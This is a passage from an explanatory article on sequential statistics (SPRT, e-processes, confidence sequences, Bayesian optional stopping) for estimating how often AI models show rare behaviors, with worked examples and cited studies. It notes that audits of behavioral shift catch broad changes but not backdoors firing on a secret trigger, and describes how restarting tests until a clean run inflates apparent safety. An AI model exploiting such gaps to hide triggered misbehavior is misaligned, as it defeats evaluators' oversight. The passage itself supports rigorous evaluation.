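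The choice matters less with a larger cap. With a cap of 1,000 samples, only 2.1% of tests are undecided when the true rate is 0.1%, and 1.0% when it is 1%. Choosing the better-supported rate then gives 2.8% false positives and 5.2% false negatives. In the running example, this rule would give 0.1%, but the observed rate of 0.3% is in the range where the decision is least reliable.

ISO fixes the cap and the final decision rule before inspection starts, and includes both when calculating the plan's error rates. It warns that cutting off an ordinary sequential plan distorts those rates. It also forbids inspectors from switching between types of plan partway through, since the results so far could influence the choice.

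### When the data choose the hypotheses

Wald's guarantee requires the evaluator to name both rates before sampling and to make one final decision. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, found that the guarantee failed in a setting that meets neither condition. In their setting, a program answers a question by sampling several answers from a language model and returning the one with the most support. They used the SPRT to decide when the leading answer had enough support to stop sampling.

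This version of the test estimates its two rates from answers it has already sampled. If a different answer takes the lead, the program resets the total to zero and estimates the rates again. Reaching the lower limit also resets the total instead of ending the test, so a weak answer can get several chances to pass, as a model does when an evaluator retests it until it has a clean run. The restarts and changing hypotheses invalidate the SPRT's guarantee on error rates. Singh and Chowdhury also blame the check after every answer, but the SPRT is designed to allow for that.

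The test still performed well in practice. On a set of 500 math problems, with samples capped at 512 per problem, its final answers were correct 76.4% of the time after an average of 18 samples. The replacement, which does have a valid limit on false positives, was correct 78.0% of the time but needed an average of 196 samples. The SPRT stopped before the cap on every problem, while the replacement did so on only 65.2%. When the replacement reaches the cap, it returns the leading answer without certifying majority support.

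An evaluator of rare behaviors could lose the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose the first hit comes on sample 20, and the evaluator only then chooses 5% as the unacceptable rate, to match the result. The hit adds ln(50), or 3.912, and the 19 misses subtract 0.956. The total is 2.956, which is enough to decide against the model after a single hit. If the evaluator had named 1% beforehand, the total would be only 2.131 and the test would continue. The proof of the error limit requires one rate that makes every rejecting sequence at least 19 times as probable. No single rate does that here, because the evaluator would have chosen a different rate if the hit had come at a different time. An evaluator who can't name an unacceptable rate in advance needs a method that works without one, such as an e-process.

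## How can an interval stay valid whenever sampling stops?

Statisticians can measure the evidence against a null hypothesis by imagining a gambler who bets against it. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich, however long the betting goes on. Statisticians have used this fact to build "anytime-valid" tests and confidence intervals, which stay valid even if an evaluator checks them after every sample and stops sampling for any reason.

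### Betting against a hit rate

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each sample, the gambler bets all their current wealth on terms that would be fair or unfavorable to the gambler if the null hypothesis were true. The outcome multiplies that wealth by some factor. More wealth means more evidence against the null.

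Suppose the null hypothesis is that the hit rate is at most 0.1%, and the gambler suspects that it is 1%. A suitable bet multiplies wealth by 1%/0.1%, or 10, after a hit and by 99%/99.9%, or about 0.991, after a miss. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average factor is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1

so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, hits are scarcer and the gambler loses on average, so the bet tests every rate up to 0.1% at once.

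The wealth in this example is the likelihood ratio used in the SPRT. Ramdas and colleagues note that when the alternative is a single known rate, this bet makes wealth grow faster in the long run than any other.

The running wealth is an e-process, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, but Ramdas and Wang wrote in 2025 that the term was about five years old.

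If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). To keep the false positive rate at most 5%, the evaluator rejects the null when wealth reaches 20. This works for the same reason that no quitting rule can make a fair game profitable. If many gamblers played a fair game and each quit on reaching 20, their average final wealth would be at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would be above 1 even if all the others lost everything.

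The gambler here can't borrow, and so can't beat a fair game by doubling the stake after every loss. Casino gamblers sometimes try this, but it requires unlimited credit.

Being free to stop at any time doesn't relax the other assumptions. The null hypothesis must hold for each new sample, given all the earlier ones, and clustered samples violate this. In the earlier example, an evaluator runs each prompt 100 times and only one prompt in 50 ever provokes the behavior, for an overall rate of 1%. If the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 1% by betting on 2%, each hit doubles the wealth, and a provoking prompt produces about 50 hits. The evaluator will wrongly reject the null about half the time.

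### Why the bet must come before the outcome

A bet that doubles a gambler's money if a fair coin lands heads and loses it all on tails is fair, and so is the reverse bet. But a gambler who could choose between them after seeing the toss would double the money every time. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses this example to show that an investigator can't run two e-processes and report whichever ends higher. Reporting their average is valid because it is equivalent to putting half the stake on each bet beforehand.

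Polson and colleagues also tested a less obvious version of the same mistake. They simulated 10,000 series of up to 500 fair coin tosses, stopping each series as soon as the wealth reached 20. When the gambler bet throughout that the coin landed heads 65% of the time, 4.2% of the series ended in a false rejection, within the 5% limit. When they replaced 65% with the rate that best fitted all the tosses so far, false rejections rose to 22.5%. The fitted rate depends on the latest toss, so the gambler can adjust the bet after seeing the result. Fitting the rate only to earlier tosses would restore the guarantee.

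A preset bet is safe but can be useless. In another simulation, the coin landed heads 55% of the time and the gambler bet on 80%. The null hypothesis of a fair coin was false, yet the gambler's wealth didn't reach 20 within 300 tosses in any of 500 series. It tended to shrink, because 80% was so far from the true rate that a fair coin fit the tosses better. A gambler who doesn't know the true rate can avoid this by spreading the stake over many possible rates.

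### From bets to intervals

An evaluator can turn a test of one hit rate into an interval by running the test for every possible rate at once. Each candidate rate *p* has its own gambler, who bets that the true rate is different. The interval consists of every *p* whose gambler's money has not yet reached 20.

The evaluator tests infinitely many candidate rates but needs no correction for multiple tests, because an interval is wrong only if it excludes the true rate. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The resulting series of intervals is called a confidence sequence, and with at least 95% probability, all of its intervals contain the true rate.

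This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary confidence interval's. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that it holds even if someone looks back over the whole series and picks the most favorable moment.

For hit rates, the gamblers can spread their stakes according to a beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two settings, *a* and *b*. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a general formula for outcomes of any number of types. With two types, hit and miss, the wealth of the gambler betting against *p* after *s* hits in *n* samples is

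wealth = B(a + s, b + n − s) / (B(a, b) × pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ)

where B is the beta function, and for whole numbers B(x, y) = (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!.

This is equivalent to a gambler who bets before each sample on an updated guess of the hit rate, (*a* + hits so far)/(*a* + *b* + samples so far). The guarantee holds because every bet uses only earlier results.

With *a* = *b* = 1, the stake is spread uniformly over all rates. After *n* samples without a hit, the formula reduces to

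wealth = 1 / ((n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ)

After 1,000 clean samples, the wealth of the gambler betting against *p* reaches 20 if (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ is at most 1/20,020. This holds for every *p* above 0.99%, so the interval excludes those rates.

The uniform spread is inefficient when the behavior is rare because it puts 99% of the stake on rates above 1%. Setting *b* to 100 moves most of the stake below 1%. The wealth after a clean run of n samples becomes 100/((100 + n)(1 − p)ⁿ), and the upper limit after 1,000 clean samples falls to 0.54%. The next table compares several settings with the simpler limit for a clean run, which can't be recalculated the same way after the first hit. The last row is a general-purpose bound.

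| Method | After 100 clean samples | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Clean samples needed to exclude 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-run limit | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.030% | 2,995 |
| Beta(1, 1,000) | 3.0% | 0.37% | 0.054% | 4,741 |
| Beta(1, 100) | 3.6% | 0.54% | 0.076% | 7,296 |
| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 7.3% | 0.99% | 0.12% | 12,417 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | 17% | 5.5% | 1.8% | About 3.4 million |

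Part of the gap between the first row and the others arises because the clean-run limit is only an upper limit, while the other methods also give a lower one.

In the running example of 3 hits in 1,000, the uniform mixture gives an interval from about 0.007% to 1.64%. The exact interval for a fixed 1,000 samples runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, so being free to stop at any time doubles the width. With Beta(1, 100), the interval is 0.03% to 1.11%, about a third wider than the fixed-sample one. Howard and colleagues found similar widening for averages of other kinds of data. One of their mixture bounds stayed within twice the width of a fixed-sample interval as the sample size varied by a factor of 100,000.

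The evaluator can also keep the tightest limits reached so far, because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once. Suppose the first of the three hits came on sample 601. With Beta(1, 100), the upper limit after 600 clean samples was 0.82%. The evaluator can still report 0.82% at sample 1,000, although the formula for all 1,000 samples gives 1.11%.

The guarantee holds for any *a* and *b* chosen before sampling, but a poor choice makes the interval wider. Beta(1, 1,000) looks best in the table because a run with no hits favors a gambler who expects a rate near 0.1%. If the behavior is common, with 50 hits in 1,000 samples, the same setting gives an interval from 1.1% to 13%, while the uniform mixture gives 2.8% to 8.0%. Beta(1, 100) does nearly as well as the uniform mixture in that case, and is a reasonable default for an evaluator who expects a rate below 1% but isn't sure.

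### Why general-purpose bounds do badly at low rates

Many published confidence sequences start from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses one to decide whether a model answers a given question reliably enough. The program samples answers to the question until the interval for the error rate lies wholly above or below a chosen limit. With natural logarithms and a 5% error probability, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

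√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n) )

Statisticians call this kind of bound "stitched", because its proof joins together separate bounds for successive ranges of sample size.

After 1,000 samples, the Hoeffding margin is 5.5 percentage points, whether the evaluator has seen no hits or 500. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at a rate of 50%. At a rate of 0.1%, the actual variance is about 250 times smaller. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many samples, while the mixture limit for a clean run shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*n*. Excluding a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3.4 million clean samples with the Hoeffding bound, more than 450 times as many as with Beta(1, 100).

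A similar formula from Howard and colleagues gives a margin of 6.5 points after 1,000 samples. Its constants are larger than Mohandas's, which is necessary for the guarantee to hold indefinitely at rates near 50%. In practice, Howard and colleagues prefer mixtures and recommend their stitched bound only when a simple formula is essential.

Mohandas chose Hoeffding's inequality because it requires few assumptions and the grader, the program that checks the answers, may be unreliable. An unreliable grader isn't a good reason to avoid the beta mixture, because the grader's flags are still yes-or-no outcomes with some underlying rate, and the mixture gives valid limits on that rate. Neither method corrects for the grader's mistakes.

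The experiments are also a poor guide to rare behaviors, since they allowed error rates of up to 40% and at most 40 samples per question. Some results don't fit the formula. Easy questions passed after an average of 9.3 samples, but by the formula even an error-free run needs 17 samples to bring the upper limit below 40%.

### Betting on which model produces the next hit

To compare two models, an evaluator can bet on which one will produce the next hit. Suppose the evaluator picks model A or model B at random, with equal probability, for each run. If their hit rates are equal, the next hit is equally likely to come from either. If A's rate is four times B's, the next hit has an 80% chance of coming from A.

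A gambler who expects that 80% share multiplies their wealth by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, when a hit comes from A and by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, when it comes from B. Misses leave wealth unchanged. Six straight hits from A raise it to 16.8 and a seventh raises it to 26.8, so it takes seven straight hits to reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal.

This bet tests for a difference in only one direction. An evaluator who doesn't know which model is worse can put half the stake on each, but then needs eight straight hits. The table compares both bets with the ordinary two-sided sign test, repeated after every hit.

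| Hits from the better model | Hits from the worse model needed: repeated sign test | Bet on one named model | Stake split between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 18 |

The split bet needs two or three more hits than the sign test at each stage, but its false positive rate stays at or below 5% however long sampling continues. The repeated sign test's false positive rate passes 10% by the twentieth hit.

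If A's rate is four times B's, the wealth from betting on A reaches 20 after about 17 hits on average. At rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, that takes about 3,500 samples from each model. Wealth tends to shrink if A's rate is less than about twice B's, even when A is the worse model.

Lindon and Malek avoid this by spreading the stake over every possible share. Their mixture is certain to reject eventually if the rates differ at all. With a uniform spread, it also needs eight straight hits from one model to reject, but after that it requires slightly more hits than the split bet. For example, if the better model has produced two hits, the other must have produced 14 instead of 12.

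Ignoring the misses also keeps the test valid when the chance of a hit changes over time, provided it changes equally for both models. Lindon and Malek cite an example from Wald, in which testers fire two guns at the same target in gusty wind. The chance of hitting the target varies from shot to shot, but the wind affects both guns equally, so equally accurate guns are still equally likely to score the next hit. Likewise, an evaluator could switch to harder prompts halfway through a comparison, as long as both models switch together. If the evaluator runs A twice as often as B, A's expected share of the hits when the models have equal rates is two thirds instead of one half.

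### Auditing a model for changes

An early use of such bets on language models was to test for unannounced changes in a model's behavior. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator who has certified a model and later wants to check that the company still offers it. The regulator sends each prompt to both the certified version and the current one. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity.

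A small neural network places the bets. It converts each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + (number for the certified model's answer) − (number for the current model's answer)

If the two versions behave identically, the two numbers have the same average and the bet is fair. The researchers train the network to increase wealth using only earlier batches of answers, so each bet is fixed before its outcome. The regulator can also set a tolerance for small changes, which slightly reduces the factor at every step.

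Richter and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models. They removed the models' safety training in stages and saved ten altered versions of each. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 samples in batches of 100. The false positive rate stayed below 4% when they compared a model with itself.

They then tried the version with a tolerance. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and set the tolerance to the change produced by altering only the model's sampling settings. The test detected a change in all five fine-tuned models, one of which had become more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. In another experiment, the test compared Llama 3 with a specialist multilingual model on translation and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only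 100 samples.

These are broad changes that affect many answers. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated ones, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only in response to a secret trigger. Rare behaviors are hard for it to detect because no single sample can double the wealth. Suppose the current model misbehaves once in 1,000 samples and otherwise gets exactly the same scores as the certified one. Wealth can grow only on those rare samples, so reaching 20 takes at least five of them, or about 5,000 samples, and more while the network is still learning what to bet on. The bet on the next hit can't grow wealth any faster, since its factor can't exceed 2 either. A bet against a known low rate can grow it much faster, as in the earlier example where a single hit multiplied wealth by 10.

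More recent work applies the same tools to general evaluation. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build intervals for a model's average performance that remain valid as evaluators request more graded samples. To reduce grading, it also uses approximate scores, which it sets before the evaluation starts. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies e-processes to model rankings, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to audits in which earlier results determine what to test next.

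### What the freedom to stop costs

The main drawback is lower power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* measures this loss in simulated trials of a reading app, with equal numbers of pupils using and not using it. The researchers checked the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, for a total of 100 looks. They simulated 20,000 trials in which the app had no effect and 20,000 in which it raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

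When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave the 37.6% false positive rate mentioned earlier. The rate had already reached 19.5% by 100 pupils per group. The researchers also ran three e-processes that spread their stakes over narrower or wider ranges of possible effects, and these gave false positives in 2.1%, 2.2% and 1.8% of trials.

False positive rates well below the permitted 5% mean the test has less power than it could. Ville's inequality allows for betting that continues forever, but the trial ended at 1,000 pupils per group. Wealth could also rise above 20 and fall back between looks without anyone noticing. Part of each stake was also on effects much larger or smaller than the data would support. The coin simulation by Polson and colleagues, which used a single preset bet and a check after every toss, came closer to the limit, at 4.2%.

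When the app did work, the e-processes were much slower to detect it than a test with a sample size fixed in advance. The table shows the e-process with the middle spread.

| Pupils per group | E-process has detected the effect | Fixed-sample test planned for that size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 52% |
| 400 | 48% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 99% |

The first two fixed-sample figures come from the study, and the last follows from the same formula. At 200 pupils per group, the three e-processes had detected 17% to 21% of effects, so changing the spread made little difference. By 1,000 pupils, they had detected 89% to 95%.

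Each row compares the e-process with a different fixed-sample test, and an investigator can run only one of those tests. A test planned for 200 pupils per group gives an insignificant result 48% of the time, and the investigator can't then simply add more pupils, as they could with the e-process. The e-process eventually detects the effect in 92% of trials, and about half of its trials finished by 400 pupils per group. A fixed-sample test would need about 570 per group in every trial to match that detection rate. So if the effect is real, the e-process can need fewer pupils in a typical trial, although an unlucky one runs to 1,000.

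If there is no effect, the fixed-sample test needs fewer samples. It stops at 570, while about 98% of the e-process trials continue to 1,000, because they stop early only when they accumulate enough evidence of an effect.

The third evaluator in the running example, who rejected a hit rate of 1 in 2,000 after 3 hits in 1,000 samples, would also have found an e-process stricter. A gambler who had bet from the start on a rate of 0.3%, the rate the evaluator later observed, would have had 17.8 units at that point, the most that any preset rate could have given. With Beta(1, 100), the gambler would have had 5.4 units, and with the uniform mixture only 0.08.

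The evaluator who bet on 0.3% would have reached a wealth of 20 if the third hit had come by sample 953. More samples could still settle the question. If the true rate is 0.3%, each further 100 samples would multiply the wealth by a geometric mean of about 1.3, so the evaluator could expect to pass 20 soon. The fixed-sample test gives no valid way to use those extra samples.

An evaluator who is certain to take exactly 1,000 samples and analyze them once should use a fixed-sample test, because an anytime-valid interval would be wider with no benefit. An e-process is most useful when nobody knows in advance when sampling will stop, perhaps because the budget may change or another team may continue the search. If the evaluator plans only a few looks at the data, a group sequential design loses less power. If the model may well be safe, the evaluator should track the confidence sequence as well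 as the wealth. With Beta(1, 100), an evaluator who has seen no instances of the behavior can stop at sample 7,296 and validly conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, even though the wealth of a gambler betting on a higher rate would have kept falling.

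## Does a Bayesian analysis make the stopping rule irrelevant?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible hit rates before any sampling. The evaluator multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed results at each rate, and rescales to get the posterior, the updated distribution. If the evaluator chooses the prior without regard to the stopping rule, the posterior is the same under any rule that depends only on the recorded results. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time without having to widen the intervals to correct for it. But the chance of a misleading posterior at a particular true rate still depends on the stopping rule, and for rare behaviors the prior can matter even more.

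### One likelihood, two p-values

In the running example, one evaluator fixed 1,000 samples and got 3 hits, and another sampled until the third hit, which came on sample 1,000. At a hit rate *p*, the probabilities of these results are

1,000 samples fixed: 166,167,000 × p³(1 − p)⁹⁹⁷

three hits fixed: 498,501 × p³(1 − p)⁹⁹⁷

The large numbers count the possible positions of the hits. The second plan allows fewer positions because the third hit has to fall on the last sample. Neither number depends on *p*, so each cancels when an evaluator compares two rates. Under either plan, the results are 3.7 times as probable at 0.3% as at 0.1%, and about 30 times as probable at 0.3% as at 1%.

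The p-values can differ, though.

| Claim the evaluator wants to support | p-value, 1,000 samples fixed | p-value, three hits fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 1% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| The rate is above 0.1% | 0.080 | 0.080 |

To support a rate below 1%, the evaluator who fixed 1,000 samples calculates the probability of three or fewer hits. The evaluator who waited for the third hit calculates the probability that it would come on sample 1,000 or later, which means at most two hits in the first 999. A series whose third hit comes on sample 700, with no more hits by sample 1,000, counts toward the first p-value but not the second, because the evaluator waiting for three hits would have stopped at 700. At a rate of 1%, all the series with a third hit before sample 1,000 and no fourth by then have a total probability of 0.007, which is the whole difference between the two p-values.

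For the claim that the rate is above 0.1%, the two calculations cover the same event, because there are at least three hits in 1,000 samples if and only if the third hit comes by sample 1,000. This is also why the exact intervals for the two plans share a lower limit, though their upper limits differ.

### The case for ignoring the plan

Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function for the observed data (Berger and Wolpert, *The Likelihood Principle*, 1988). It follows that the reason for stopping doesn't affect the evidence, unless that reason carries information about the rate that the data don't. This is the stopping rule principle, which George Barnard proposed in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage, later a leading Bayesian, heard it from Barnard in 1952 and thought it a scandal that a professional could advance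 "an idea so patently wrong". By 1962 Savage could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

That year Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that many non-Bayesians accept. The first is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant, and the second is that pure noise is irrelevant. In the running example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the evaluator stops after 1,000 samples or after three hits, and the third hit comes on sample 1,000. The first idea implies that the evidence is whatever the chosen plan would have provided on its own. Both plans give this exact series the same probability at every hit rate, so once the series is known, the coin toss is pure noise with no information about the rate. Together, the two ideas imply that the evidence is the same under both plans. Birnbaum later rejected the principle because it conflicts with the control of error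 rates.

Berger and Wolpert add an argument about accuracy. For this series, the usual estimate is 0.30% if the plan fixed 1,000 samples, and Haldane's unbiased estimate is 0.20% if it fixed three hits. If a coin toss chose the plan, always reporting 0.25% for this series would give a smaller average squared error than switching between 0.30% and 0.20%, whatever the true rate. This makes the estimate under inverse sampling biased, but Berger and Wolpert consider bias a suspect criterion.

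Francis Anscombe made the case most bluntly in 1963, in a long review of Peter Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*. He had described sampling to a foregone conclusion nine years earlier, but he still argued that the likelihood principle should replace error rates in interpreting data. Berger and Wolpert quote his verdict that "Sequential analysis is a hoax," but qualify it because an investigator still has to decide when to stop. Anscombe studied that decision in some detail in the same review, on the ethical ground that a trial shouldn't keep patients on the worse treatment longer than necessary.

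Bayesian analysis also has a practical advantage. An evaluator who inherits a log of 1,000 samples with no record of the stopping rule can still calculate a posterior, but not an ordinary p-value.

The principle covers only the reason for stopping, so it doesn't permit an evaluator to leave out data. Someone who restarts after every hit and reports only the final clean run has discarded part of the likelihood. The reason for stopping can also be evidence about the rate. If a developer suspends the evaluator's account after its monitoring detects harmful output that the evaluator's grader missed, the analysis has to include the suspension.

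### A rule chosen to mislead

Critics reply that an investigator can choose a stopping rule that produces the desired conclusion. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) argues that ignoring the rule makes it too easy to find evidence for a false claim.

Bayesian intervals are open to this abuse. Suppose two models have equal hit rates, and the evaluator puts a uniform prior on model A's share of the hits and stops as soon as the 95% posterior interval excludes one half. The evaluator can stop after five hits if they all come from the same model, which happens 6.25% of the time. Within 20 hits, the chance of wrongly excluding equality is 17.5%, compared with 10.7% for the repeated sign test. With unlimited sampling, that chance is 100%.

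Berger and Wolpert discuss a similar example and accept the arithmetic. They respond that a smooth prior gives exact equality no special plausibility. Someone who thinks the rates may be equal should assign that possibility its own probability. With a 50% prior probability of equality and the rest spread uniformly, five straight hits from one model still leave a 16% probability that the rates are equal.

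The evaluator could instead stop when a Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold. A Bayes factor is a ratio of likelihoods, each averaged over the prior within its hypothesis. If the null is simple, meaning it specifies a single value such as a share of exactly one half, a Bayes factor against it with a fixed prior is an e-process. When the null is true, the Bayes factor therefore has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k*. With the uniform prior, reaching 20 takes eight straight hits rather than five.

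### Correct on average over the prior

When Bayesians call optional stopping harmless, they usually mean that a Bayes factor can be interpreted the same way under any stopping rule. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, call this calibration. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely and sampling stops with a Bayes factor of exactly 10. Every series of results that ends this way is ten times as probable under the favored hypothesis as under the other, so the total probability of all such series is too. Among tests that end at 10, the favored hypothesis is therefore true in ten out of eleven, whatever the stopping rule.

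Estimates have the same property, which matters for the inflated rates that come from stopping at the first sighting. Suppose the true rates in a large collection of models follow a Beta(1, 1,000) distribution, with an average of 0.1%, and an evaluator tests each model until its first hit. Among the searches that end at sample 200, the average true rate is 0.17%, exactly the posterior mean that this prior gives. Dividing hits by samples would give 0.5%. By using the posterior mean, the evaluator corrects this bias without taking the stopping rule into account.

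The correction works only if the prior matches the collection. A uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 0.99% for the same search, almost six times too high. It also worsens the original overestimation. If the true rate is 0.1% and the evaluator stops at the first hit, the uniform-prior estimate averages 1.1%, compared with 0.69% for 1/*N*.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show a similar failure in tests of averages. They simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, stopping when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the reported odds were correct. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the reported odds were somewhat wrong with a fixed sample size and much too high in experiments that stopped early. Optional stopping therefore makes the conclusions more sensitive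 to a poor choice of prior.

### Where default priors and broad hypotheses fail

Many Bayesians use a default prior, which they choose for convenience or for its mathematical properties rather than to express their beliefs. Jeffreys' prior is a common choice for hit rates. For a fixed number of samples it is Beta(½, ½), which puts about ten times as much probability on rates within one percentage point of 0% or 100% as on rates between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use this prior whether they would bet at those odds, and most said no.

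Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, because its formula uses the information the experiment is expected to provide. If the evaluator samples until a fixed number of hits, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior isn't a true probability distribution, but it gives a usable posterior after at least one hit. For 3 hits in 1,000 samples, applying Jeffreys' formula to each design gives a posterior mean of 0.35% if the evaluator planned to stop at 1,000 samples and 0.30% if the evaluator planned to stop at the third hit.

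A broad null hypothesis creates a separate problem, even with a fixed prior. Polson and colleagues point out that a Bayes factor's error limit then applies only to an average over the rates in the null. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model is acceptable against an alternative rate of 1%. Under the null, the model has a 90% chance of a 0.01% rate and a 10% chance of a 0.1% rate. A single hit in the first 102 samples pushes the Bayes factor above 20.

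The Bayes factor wrongly reaches 20 about 2.4% of the time when averaged over the two acceptable rates, well within the 5% limit. But for models with a rate of 0.1%, it does so about 15% of the time. The average is low because the evaluator assumed that such models were uncommon. Testing against 0.1% alone, as in the earlier betting example, keeps the error rate within 5% for every acceptable model.

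For some broad null hypotheses, a special prior extends the guarantee to every value in the null. Hendriksen and colleagues prove this for a common test of averages with unknown spread. Stopping rules for that test have also performed well in simulations, but de Heide and Grünwald caution against assuming the same for tables of counts. Hit rates lack the mathematical symmetry that the special priors require.

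### How much the prior matters for rare behaviors

With few hits or none, the data can't outweigh the prior. The table shows how four priors change the result.

| Prior | Average rate before sampling | 95% upper limit after 1,000 clean samples | Average rate after a first hit at sample 200 | Average rate after 3 hits in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.30% | 0.99% | 0.40% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.19% | 0.75% | 0.35% |
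| Beta(1, 100) | 1.0% | 0.27% | 0.66% | 0.36% |
| Beta(1, 1,000) | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.20% |

After a single hit, the highest estimate is about six times the lowest. After three hits in 1,000 samples, it is twice the lowest, and after twelve hits in 4,000, the estimates range only from 0.26% to 0.32%.

After 1,000 clean samples, the uniform prior gives almost the same upper limit as the clean-run formula. Jeffreys' prior gives a limit about a third lower, 0.19%, which makes the model look safer but gives less protection against passing a model wrongly. A model with a rate just above 0.19% has about a 15% chance of producing 1,000 clean samples, so an evaluator who declared every model with a clean run to be below 0.19% would wrongly pass about 15% of models at that rate, rather than 5%.

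The Beta(1, 1,000) prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 999 imaginary clean samples, which would cost about $200,000 to collect at the $200 a run assumed earlier. The prior may be reasonable if earlier versions of the model passed extensive tests, but a reader who doubts that those tests still apply has no reason to accept it.

Priors matter even more if the evaluator allows for the possibility that the behavior never occurs. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero. If the other 50% is spread uniformly over all rates, 1,000 clean samples raise the probability of zero to 99.9%. If that 50% instead follows a Beta(1, 1,000) distribution, the same samples raise it only to 67%. The uniform prior gives the higher figure because it implies that a model capable of the behavior would probably show it very often. An evaluator could report near certainty that a model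 never misbehaves when the result depends mostly on that implausible assumption.

### Reporting to people with other priors

In a Bayesian analysis, people who share a prior and a model of the data can agree on a posterior without knowing the stopping rule. But a developer and a regulator may have different priors. After 1,000 clean samples, a developer who starts from Beta(1, 1,000) can correctly calculate an 86% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, while a regulator who starts from a uniform prior correctly calculates 63%.

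The frequentist argument shows that a stopping rule can make false conclusions more common at a particular true rate. This matters to a regulator who is worried about one model and doesn't want to rely on an average over hypothetical models. It also matters when the person choosing the stopping rule has an interest in the result. But the argument doesn't show that identical results contain different evidence about the rate when they come from different stopping rules.

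Evaluators can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the position of every hit, the grader's error rates and the stopping rule. Readers can then apply their own priors. The 3 hits in 1,000 shift the odds between a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.1% by a factor of about eight toward 0.1%. A reader who initially thought 1% was ten times as likely will now find the two rates almost equally likely, while one who started with even odds will favor 0.1% by about eight to one.

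An evaluator who reports a posterior should show it under several priors and simulate how often the stopping rule leads to a wrong conclusion at fixed true rates. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes a similar proposal for clinical trials. A 2025 draft of international guidance on adaptive trials would require documentation of both the priors and the simulated error rates for Bayesian designs.

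An anytime-valid interval is the safer main result for a claim that has to convince skeptical readers. With a Beta(1, 100) prior in the running example, the 95% posterior interval is about 0.10% to 0.8%, while the confidence sequence built from the same distribution is 0.03% to 1.11%. The posterior interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average if true rates follow the prior. The confidence sequence's guarantee holds whatever the true rate is, so a reader who rejects the prior can still rely on it.

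## What if the tests or the model change along the way?

Most of the methods so far assume that every sample comes from the same model and the same distribution of prompts. Many searches for rare behaviors deliberately change the prompt distribution as they go. An auditor who gets one suspicious answer tries similar prompts next, because that is a quick way to find more. The hit count is then a poor guide to how often users will encounter the behavior, even if the auditor chooses carefully when to stop.

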